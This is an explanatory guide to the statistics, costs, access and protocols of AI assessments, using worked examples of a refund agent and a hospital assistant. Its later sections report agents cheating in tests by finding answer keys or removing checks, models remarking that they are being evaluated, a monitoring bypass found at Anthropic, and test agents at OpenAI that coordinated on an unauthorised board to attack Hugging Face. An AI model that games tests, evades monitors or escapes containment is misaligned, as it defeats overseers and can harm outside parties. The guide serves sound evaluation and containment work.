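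The formula assumes that the checkers draw drafts at random from real use, that the assistant doesn't change during the test, and that the checkers recognise every dangerous error. If they miss half of the dangerous errors, they need 598 clean drafts instead of 299. The trials also have to be independent. Two hundred letters about hip replacements may not be, because letters built from one template may succeed or fail together.

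Even when these assumptions hold, the result covers only the kinds of case in the sample. If all 299 letters came from adult wards, the result does not cover doses for children. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing automated evaluators, reports no false positives on 20 components, but calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 13.9 per cent. It adds that this limit is not guaranteed to hold for kinds of component that were not in the test.

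Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, one with no harmful answers, should change an assessor's mind. On a test the size of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, a clean result cuts the odds that a model's rate of harmful answers is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent by a factor of about 14. When the two rates compared are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the odds of the higher rate only fall to 0.77 times what they were. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds of the higher rate, so Kaur recommends that assessors stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

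A good red team can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose an attack works on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Cutting the odds as much with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them without a harmful response, if unsafe models responded harmfully to 0.1 per cent of prompts and safe ones to 0.05 per cent. Kaur chose these figures for illustration. A real red team would first have to estimate its attack's success rates by trying it on models already known to be safe or unsafe. If the attack worked equally often on both, its failure would give no evidence about whether a model was safe, however high its success rate.

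### New cases and repeated runs

An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so assessors often run each task several times. But a repeated run usually adds less information than a new task. The difference depends on the correlation *r* between runs of the same task, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task. A repeat adds as much information as a new task when *r* is 0, and none when *r* is 1, because the agent then always gets the same result on a given task.

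Statisticians divide the total number of runs by the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, to find the equivalent number of independent runs, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. Suppose the shoe shop runs its refund agent ten times on each of 100 tasks, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. More repeats of the same tasks could never raise that figure above 200 (100 divided by 0.5). The shop would learn more about the agent's average success rate by running 200 different tasks once each, with a fifth of the computing.

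Correlations in practice can be higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule is about 0.9. Its thousands of questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. A model that scores 75 per cent has a margin of error of 7.5 points either way, instead of the 1.2 points you would get by treating every question as independent, and the benchmark can't separate the three leading models.

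Automated judges have the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A hospital that asks one model to grade every letter ten times is mostly paying for extra grades that add little information.

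### Telling two systems apart

Suppose the shop has a choice between one agent that handles 80 per cent of requests correctly and another that handles 85 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs this many independent cases for each agent:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection, which statisticians call power. If the shop runs each task ten times with a correlation of 0.5, it needs only 495 tasks per agent, but the number of runs rises from 900 to 4,950. The extra runs could still be sensible if an expert has to write every task by hand.

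Testing both agents on the same cases usually requires fewer cases. If the agents get different results on 15 requests in every 100, about 470 shared cases are enough, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise to the comparison. A team with a fixed budget can instead calculate and report the smallest difference its test could reliably detect, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does. With 200 separate cases per agent, the shop could tell 80 per cent from 90 per cent, but not 80 per cent from 85.

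Published comparisons often fall short of this. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined seven agent benchmarks and listed 35 steps at which a more expensive agent appeared to be more accurate than a cheaper one. For 27 of them, it was unclear from the data whether the improvement was real. The paper recommends "successive halving", in which testers try every candidate on a few tasks, drop the weaker half, and spend more on those that remain. On one software-engineering benchmark, this method met the paper's target for choosing an agent at 6.6 per cent of the cost of testing every agent fully. It suits a buyer drawing up a shortlist, but the winner still needs a full test against the buyer's own requirements.

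### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

A margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication also known as AI 800-3, distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

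Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 80 per cent of runs in the example of 100 tasks run ten times each. The margin of error for its benchmark accuracy is about 1.8 points either way, because the only uncertainty is how consistently it handles those 100 tasks. The margin for its generalized accuracy is about 5.8 points, because another 100 tasks might have been easier or harder. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests of code. Repeated runs can remove nearly all the uncertainty about a fixed benchmark, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems.

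Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. The margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy (on new questions) than for benchmark accuracy (on the questions tested), and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore correctly report in a press release that one model beat another on a set of questions, even if a buyer had no good reason to expect it to do better on new ones. The usual formula, which treats each question as a separate draw, overstated the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. A statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty gave similar scores with narrower margins for generalized accuracy, but it required more assumptions about the data.

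The same analysis can show where to spend the next part of the budget. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others, so a tester would gain more from new questions. On logic problems, the questions were more alike in difficulty and the models less consistent, so repeated runs would help more.

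Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the shop tests only tidy requests, the margin of 5.8 points doesn't account for the untidy ones real customers send.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

A claim about consistency needs repeated runs. Suppose the refund agent fails on 20 per cent of requests. If it always fails on orders with two discount codes, the shop can send those orders to staff. If every request has a 20 per cent chance of failing, staff would have to check them all. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a single accuracy figure can't distinguish these two cases.

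On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, an agent's success rate can drop from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when it has to succeed in all eight runs of a task, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). If every run had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the agent would pass all eight less than 2 per cent of the time (0.6⁸). If it always failed on the same tasks and passed the rest, the figure would stay at 60 per cent. The agent therefore does some tasks dependably, while its results on others vary.

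*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the Princeton comment, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced faults such as tools that stopped responding, and asked the agents how confident they were. One of their 12 measures scores consistency as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

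Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks. Most agents coped well with technical faults, but many had trouble when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at recognising which tasks they had failed. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a worrying result for the shoe shop.

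The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent setup on each. It included 26 τ-bench tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. If runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, five runs of 26 tasks would be worth about 43 independent runs, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. Removing the faulty tasks also made most agents look better at judging their own success, because a wrong answer key penalises an agent that is rightly confident. A team should have someone check the answer key before paying for more runs.

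### What assessments cost

The most expensive method costs more than 2,000 times as much as the least expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) report the cost of running agents on shared sets of tasks. Hugging Face collects prices for more demanding benchmarks, including PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, and RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on research engineering. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The audit price is a rough estimate by Brundage and colleagues.

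| Assessment | Money | People and calendar time | Computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on eight benchmarks | About $800 | Software does the scoring | One run of each benchmark | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | One benchmark can take weeks if tasks run one at a time | 21,730 agent runs | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| One agent on PaperBench | About $9,500 | A language model does the grading | 240 hours on a graphics processor | Hugging Face |
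| One agent on RE-Bench | $140 to $840 | 71 expert attempts of up to 8 hours for the human comparison | 56 to 336 hours on advanced processors | Hugging Face |
| Investigation of an incident at OpenAI | About $400,000 in model fees | 6 days on site | AI analysis of 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages | Charnock and colleagues |
| Limited audit of one frontier system | $300,000 to $600,000 | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through a developer interface | Brundage and colleagues |
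| Laboratory trial with novices | $1.9 million | Four people for more than a year | Ordinary use of chatbots | METR's post |

The benchmark prices exclude pay for the experts who wrote the tasks and for the people who should read some of the transcripts. They also cover only one run. Hugging Face calculates that running the nine-by-nine comparison eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Developers pay again for each version they test. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through a software-engineering benchmark at several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and tries to reduce it by predicting an agent's result before the agent finishes.

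Testers can save less on agent benchmarks than on simple question-and-answer ones. According to Hugging Face, they can shrink some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but can shrink agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best. Spending more on running an agent doesn't reliably improve its score. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to run got 40 per cent right and another that cost $171 got 42 per cent.

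### Computing budgets

Assessors usually limit the computing an agent may use on each task, measured in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. An agent that reaches the limit counts as having failed, even if it was close to finishing.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models unusually large inference compute budgets on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and expert knowledge. The models had five attempts at each task, could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and could submit many answers within an attempt. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual budget limits, and newer models reached higher scores when the budget was large.

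The effect is largest for long tasks. AISI's account of this research, *More compute, more capability*, measures cybersecurity tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the most advanced models in the study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. An assessor who stopped at 2.5 million could have wrongly reported that the models could not complete the attack.

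More computing doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In the cybersecurity tests, the software also showed the models whether they had succeeded, which a real attacker's target might not do. Hugging Face reports that in most of the leaderboard's runs, setting models to reason for longer lowered accuracy.

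The right budget therefore depends on the claim. To find out whether the refund agent is good enough, the shop should test it with the computing it will have in each chat, since a larger budget would overstate how well it will perform. To claim that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, assessors should allow at least as much computing as a serious attacker could afford, and keep raising the budget until the score levels off. If the score is still rising when they stop, they have found only a lower limit on what the model can do. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely tests may cost millions of dollars a year. But an ability that is expensive to demonstrate now will probably become cheap soon, so assessors who skip the expensive test may get little warning of it.

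### What each kind of access can support

Access works like money in an assessment plan, because without it some methods are unavailable at any sample size.

| Access | What assessors can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public website or app | How the product treated an ordinary user on the day of the test | How the model behaves without its safeguards |
| Developer interface | How often the model fails over thousands of trials and, if the developer lets assessors switch off filters, what it can do without them | Whether the company uses the same version and safeguards internally |
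| Internal documents | Whether the company's own tests support its public claims | Whether staff do what the documents describe |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice, including habits that nobody wrote down | Anything that staff hide or don't know |
| Model internals and training records | Whether a model might be hiding an ability, or showed a worrying tendency earlier in training | What the company does with models it has not disclosed |

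Testing an early version of a model can reveal behaviour that is not visible in the finished one. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent during one stage of training. Such a tendency can also become hidden later if the model learns not to write it down. An assessor who sees only the released model cannot detect these changes.

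Some faults are visible only in a company's live systems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. Changing one setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from another source, which largely removed it from monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and sending more prompts through a developer interface would not have found it.

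But working on site doesn't guarantee access. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the model involved in the attack or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A report should therefore list what the assessors asked for and did not get.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and depth into four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier companies. A level describes how confident the auditor can be, which is separate from how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

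| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; developer interface and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the company conceals |
| 2: moderate | Several months; internal records, interviews and partial access to model internals | Careless practice and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
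| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks |

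They estimate that level 2 might cost $1 million or more, and that levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 immediately achievable. They recommended it as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 still needed technical research, and they thought these levels might be achievable in early and late 2027, respectively, with large investments.

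The levels are useful mainly because they limit what a reader can conclude from a favourable report. A level 1 auditor can report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but not that the company has no such system, because nobody at that level has looked for undisclosed ones. That may be enough for a buyer with a modest use for the product. Two governments that want to verify an agreement to limit training would need something close to level 4, since each would expect the other to cheat if it could.

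### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside assessors access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments. Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that a developer and its assessors have to make before one begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
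|---|---|---|
| What do they examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, the model's alignment with its developer's intentions | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
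| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or changes |
| On what terms? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
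| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and the government if they fail to act |

One argument for keeping assessors at a company continuously is that companies change their internal systems so often that a report is soon out of date. Another is that assessors who already know the systems can respond faster to an incident. Companies worry that trade secrets will leak, but they can reduce this risk by supplying the assessors' computers, restricting what leaves the building, and barring assessors from joining a competitor for some time. These arrangements are common in banking and nuclear power, but the only evidence from frontier AI comes from two short engagements that covered a narrow range of activity.

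A continuous presence also leaves assessors, who are scarce, with less time to test models elsewhere. The social ties that can bias outside assessors are likely to grow stronger after years in a shared office. Rotating the assessors would help, though each new one would need time to learn the systems.

A fixed assessment period lets everyone plan the work, but important questions may still be open on the last day. At OpenAI, the planned two days became six as the investigators asked for clarification and better data. If the period is flexible, someone has to decide when another day is no longer worthwhile.

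### When to stop buying evidence

The hospital faces the same decision with its discharge assistant, which has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. The medical director considers releasing an unsafe assistant 5 times as bad as refusing a safe one, and so would release it. The head of patient safety considers it 20 times as bad, and so would refuse.

With perfect information, they would know whether the assistant is safe and would never make a wrong decision. Its value to each of them is the expected loss from the decision they would make without it, and no test can be worth more than that. For the medical director, this limit is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. For the head of patient safety, it is 0.9, the chance that he is refusing a safe assistant.

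Real tests are worth less because their results are sometimes wrong. The test considered earlier flags 80 per cent of unsafe assistants and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the hospital follows that test's result, it has a 2 per cent chance of releasing an unsafe assistant and a 9 per cent chance of refusing a safe one.

| | Medical director | Head of patient safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong release | 5 | 20 |
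| Expected loss without the test | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected loss with the test | 0.02 × 5 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 0.02 × 20 + 0.09 = 0.49 |
| Value of the test | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Most that further evidence is worth after a clear result | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Suppose a wrong refusal would cost the hospital £200,000 in doctors' time. The test is then worth £62,000 to the medical director and £82,000 to the head of patient safety. At a price of £70,000, including any cost of the delay, only the head of patient safety would buy it. If they do buy it and it finds nothing, the medical director should pay at most £24,000 for anything more, while the head of patient safety might pay up to £96,000.

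A test that can't change the decision is worth nothing, however cheap it is. If another test flagged 30 per cent of unsafe assistants and 20 per cent of safe ones, the chance of harm would rise to 14 per cent after a flag and fall to 9 per cent after a clear result. Whatever the result, she would still release the assistant and he would still refuse it.

One objection is that these numbers are all guesses, including the 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a wrong release is 5 times or 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Multiplying guesses gives a precise figure that a committee may trust more than it should.

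The usual reply is that a testing budget already implies such costs. If a hospital declines to buy the £70,000 test and would release the assistant without it, the hospital is acting as though a wrong release would cost less than £1.1 million. A committee member may find that figure shockingly low, but would not have seen it if the committee had discussed only the price of the test.

The reply shows that the committee can't avoid the assumption by leaving it unstated, but it doesn't improve the guess. A budget may also reflect how much cash the hospital had left in March rather than any judgement about harm. The committee can rely less on any one guess by working out which guesses would justify buying the test. At £70,000, the test is worth buying if a wrong release is about 5.5 to 23 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The head of patient safety's estimate of 20 is inside that range. The medical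 director's estimate of 5 is just below it, so she would need to raise it only slightly to agree to the test.

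## Instructions for running, stopping and reporting a test

The hospital could pay £70,000 for a test and get a result it can't use if an engineer rewords the discharge assistant's prompt halfway through, or if two pharmacists grade the same mistake differently. To prevent this, the guidance in an assessment plan sets out who does what, in which order and with which settings, and what to do when something unexpected happens.

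Two pages of instructions might be enough for the shoe shop's refund agent. An engineer fixes the agent's version and settings, tries the test on 20 requests and repairs any faults in the test, then does a single run of the 1,000 requests for the pass rule. Software compares each payment with the policy. Two members of staff settle the cases the software can't read, without knowing how close the agent is to failing. The head of customer service sees no scores until the run is complete, so she can't end it early while the agent is doing well. Somebody who didn't build the agent can stop the test at any time.

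### Two guides to automated tests

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide for technical staff that came out on 30 January 2026. NIST took comments until 31 March and had not announced a final version by early December. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its guide for outside testers in July. That guide builds on NIST's draft and assumes that testers use existing benchmarks.

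| Subject | NIST's draft | The Network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and choice of benchmark | Included | Included, but not how to build a new benchmark |
| Protocol, code, running and debugging | Included | Included, with more on bringing out a model's abilities |
| Analysis of results and wording of claims | Included | Mostly left out |
| Agents | Included, for automated benchmarks | Left out, though many of the practices apply |
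| Red teaming and studies with human participants | Left out | Left out |

The Network's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a tester who used only the guide could run a sound test and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. The guide also leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can. It doesn't settle which practices a tester with little money should put first, which is what many small firms will most want to know.

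NIST's draft has a section on analysis and reporting, but concentrates on what models can do. Researchers at Princeton University object that it treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and doesn't tell testers to ask an agent how confident it is. They also want reports to state whether a person will check the system's work. An agent that gets 90 per cent of refunds right might be useful to staff who check its work, but a poor replacement for them.

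NIST has started to fill one of the other gaps. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance, which is open for comment until February 2027.

### Fixing the settings

Both guides have testers write a protocol, the full set of procedures for choosing test items, prompting the model and scoring its output. The Network lists settings that a tester might not think to record, such as which company runs the model. The same model can have different abilities at different companies, for example because one has compressed it to reduce the computing it needs or limits how much text it can read. Testers can catch a degraded copy by running a few items first and comparing the results with published scores.

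Another setting is "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Setting it to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, partly because providers process requests in batches. Testers also have to record how much reasoning they allowed the model and whether its safeguards were on.

### Tuning on separate cases

Testers who tailor a prompt to a model usually try several versions and keep the best, which can inflate the score. The guides call this tailoring capability elicitation or performance optimisation. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts on the same 100 requests, and the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent with each prompt. If chance affects each result independently, the best prompt will score about 87 per cent on average. The shop would think it had found a better prompt, but the agent would still succeed on only about 80 per cent of new requests.

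The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

- 2 to 5 items for trying things out by hand
- 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning
- 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning

These shares are only a rule of thumb and wouldn't suit the shop. If it had 1,200 requests and kept 25 per cent for the final test, the test would have 300, too few for a pass rule that needs 1,000. The shop should set aside 1,000 for the test first and tune on the other 200.

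Testers should also record every version of the prompt they tried, what they changed and why. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the final version took two attempts or two hundred.

### Reading transcripts

A small trial run exposes most large faults with little effort. If the scoring software misreads one payment in ten, a run of 20 requests has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one misread payment. But someone has to read the 20 transcripts (the full records of what the agent received, wrote and did) to notice the error.

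The Network recommends reading transcripts of failed runs and odd results in particular. Testers also need to read some successes, because checking only the failures will bias the score. Suppose the agent handles 80 of 100 requests correctly and the scorer is wrong about one in ten. The scorer marks 8 correct results as failures and 2 failures as correct, for a score of 74. Testers who check only the failures restore the 8 and report 82, because they miss the 2 failures marked as correct.

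A model may also succeed by cheating, for example by looking up the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, or removing a check that it keeps failing. Testers can use software to search thousands of transcripts for such behaviour, provided they compare its findings with those of human readers, as they would for an automatic scorer. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how NIST's AI centre used such tools to find and fix cheating in its own tests. Testers should also report any remark in which a model guesses that it is being tested.

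### Instructions for human assessors

An assessor who interviews a supplier needs instructions as much as an engineer who runs a benchmark does. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built their prototype for external assessors, who follow four steps.

1. Name the people in each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities the system affects.
2. Interview them, and collect the data, code, models and documents.
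3. Grade the system with a rubric.
4. Write a report with an overall grade and recommendations.

Assessors get a responsibility matrix along with the interview questions, rubric and report template. The matrix shows who should have done what at each stage, from deciding whether the system was worth building to monitoring it in use, so assessors know whom to ask about each task.

The rubric has separate grades for process and outcome, each running from "lagging" to "industry-leading". On one row, for example, the vendor of the hiring tool would get the lowest grade for process if it had never considered how recruiters choose applicants now. It would get the lowest grade for outcome if the recruiters' current method worked better than the tool on every relevant point.

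The overall grade has four levels, and the lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". A vendor that withholds its records therefore can't get a better grade than one that supplies them and falls short.

Two of the researchers tried out the prototype by interviewing four people about the document-tagging tool, which the company had already withdrawn, and seven about the housing tool, which was still in testing. The interviews lasted one to two hours and revealed problems that a benchmark would have missed. Leaders had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, and nobody had properly consulted its intended users. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The housing tool had passed through three teams, and people struggled to remember decisions from early in the project. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors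 with little money should start early, before a team has built anything.

The trials also exposed weaknesses in the instructions. One user of the housing tool found the questions so unlike their usual way of thinking that they weren't sure their answers had helped. The user also doubted that people who needed housing would understand the questions at all. The researchers didn't interview anyone from that group. They also didn't collect data, performance figures or documents about either system, so the trials mostly tested the half of the rubric that concerns process.

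The six outside experts generally thought that professionals could use the prototype. Three warned that assessors might judge the same evidence differently, and one expert could not imagine any former employer agreeing to an outside assessment. The researchers could test whether assessors judge differently by giving two of them the same interview transcripts and comparing their grades row by row.

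### How test conditions limit a claim

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that specialists had reviewed for security. The network's builders had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find one.

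GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. The institute's blog post on the test gives a median cost of $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

This supports only limited conclusions because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model more access at the start than the institute had intended.

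The evidence supports the conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra can dependably and cheaply break into a carefully secured simulated network by itself when its cyber safeguards are off, it has extra starting access, and there are no defenders.

The test does not support the claim that anybody with $168 can use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company. A member of the public would first have to get past the safeguards, and the test didn't measure how hard that is. A security team might notice the intruder during those five hours. An attacker would also have to find a way to the starting point that the model got by mistake.

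The test also gives no evidence that safeguards and defenders would have stopped the model. To find out, the institute could repeat the test with the setup corrected, then with a team watching the network, then with the safeguards on. Changing one condition at a time would show how much each one matters.

Switching off the safeguards was still reasonable, because the institute wanted to know what the model could do. Defenders don't need to wait for the other tests before they act. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

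### When an agent leaves the test

An agent can do damage during a test before anyone reads the transcript, whereas a tester can just write down a chatbot's terrible answer. In the July 2026 test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack.

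Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks, though the task writers hadn't realised it. Debugging a benchmark for agents is therefore partly a safety measure.

A plan for testing agents has to account for the possibility that they escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, under current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had hacked Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

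*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices. gHale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that these apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which testers often handle.

Testers first isolate the agents. They give each agent only the access its task needs, use computers that they discard afterwards, limit contact between agents, and let traffic reach only an approved list of addresses. The agencies also advise testers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in these arrangements. Someone therefore also has to watch the agents as they work. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July. Someone who read the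 records once a week could have explained the attack but would probably have been too late to stop it.

Stop conditions are events that end or pause a test without further debate. Testers should agree on them in advance, because a team with a deadline can nearly always find a reason to let a run finish. The conditions can also be too sensitive. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 agent in 1,000, a test with 20,000 agents will produce about 20 false alarms, and staff who have to restart everything each time will soon switch the monitor off. It makes more sense to pause a single agent after an ambiguous warning and stop all of them if anything gets outside the test environment.

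For the refund agent, the instructions might be:

| Event | What the tester does | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment software fails during a run | Runs the affected requests again, whatever their results were | Readers of the report |
| The scorer misreads a payment | Repairs it and rescores every request | Readers of the report |
| The agent finds the answer key | Discards the run, removes the key and starts again with new requests | The head of customer service |
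| The agent tries to reach a system outside the test | Pauses that agent, saves its records and checks the others | The shop's security staff, at once |
| Money or a message reaches a real customer | Stops every agent and cuts off its access | The customer, the head of customer service and any authority the law names |

Before restarting after either of the last two events, the shop should find out how the agent got out and check that the repair works. It also needs to store the records somewhere the agents can't reach, or they may be lost when the computers are discarded.

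NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to report incidents to affected parties, the government and the public. Outsiders need to hear quickly because they may not know that they have been attacked, or by what. The agencies also define a "near-miss", in which an agent stays within its limits but could foreseeably have broken them. Recording near-misses lets a team fix weak safeguards before anyone gets hurt.

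Who has to notify whom is less clear. More than 400 people discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as needing clarification. Until somebody settles them, a contract between the shop and its supplier should name who gives notice and how many hours they have to do so.

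### What the report has to disclose

Readers who weren't present at a test can judge it only from what the assessors report. For the refund agent, one page could cover the essentials.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 2.3, with the model that the supplier installed on 4 May |
| Settings | The shop's live instructions, computing limit and safeguards |
| Exclusions | 14 requests that the engineer replaced because two employees disagreed about what the policy required |
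| Departures from the plan | 60 requests run again after the payment software failed |
| Uncertainty | 9 wrongful payments in 1,000, so the true rate is probably between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent |
| Untested risks | Deliberate fraud, other languages and orders above £200 |

The agent passes with 9 wrongful payments, since the limit is 12. But suppose the 14 customers in the disputed requests were owed nothing and the agent would have paid them all. It would then have made 23 wrongful payments in 1,014 requests, more than the 2 per cent the shop can accept. A reader who knows about the exclusions can ask what the agent did with those requests.

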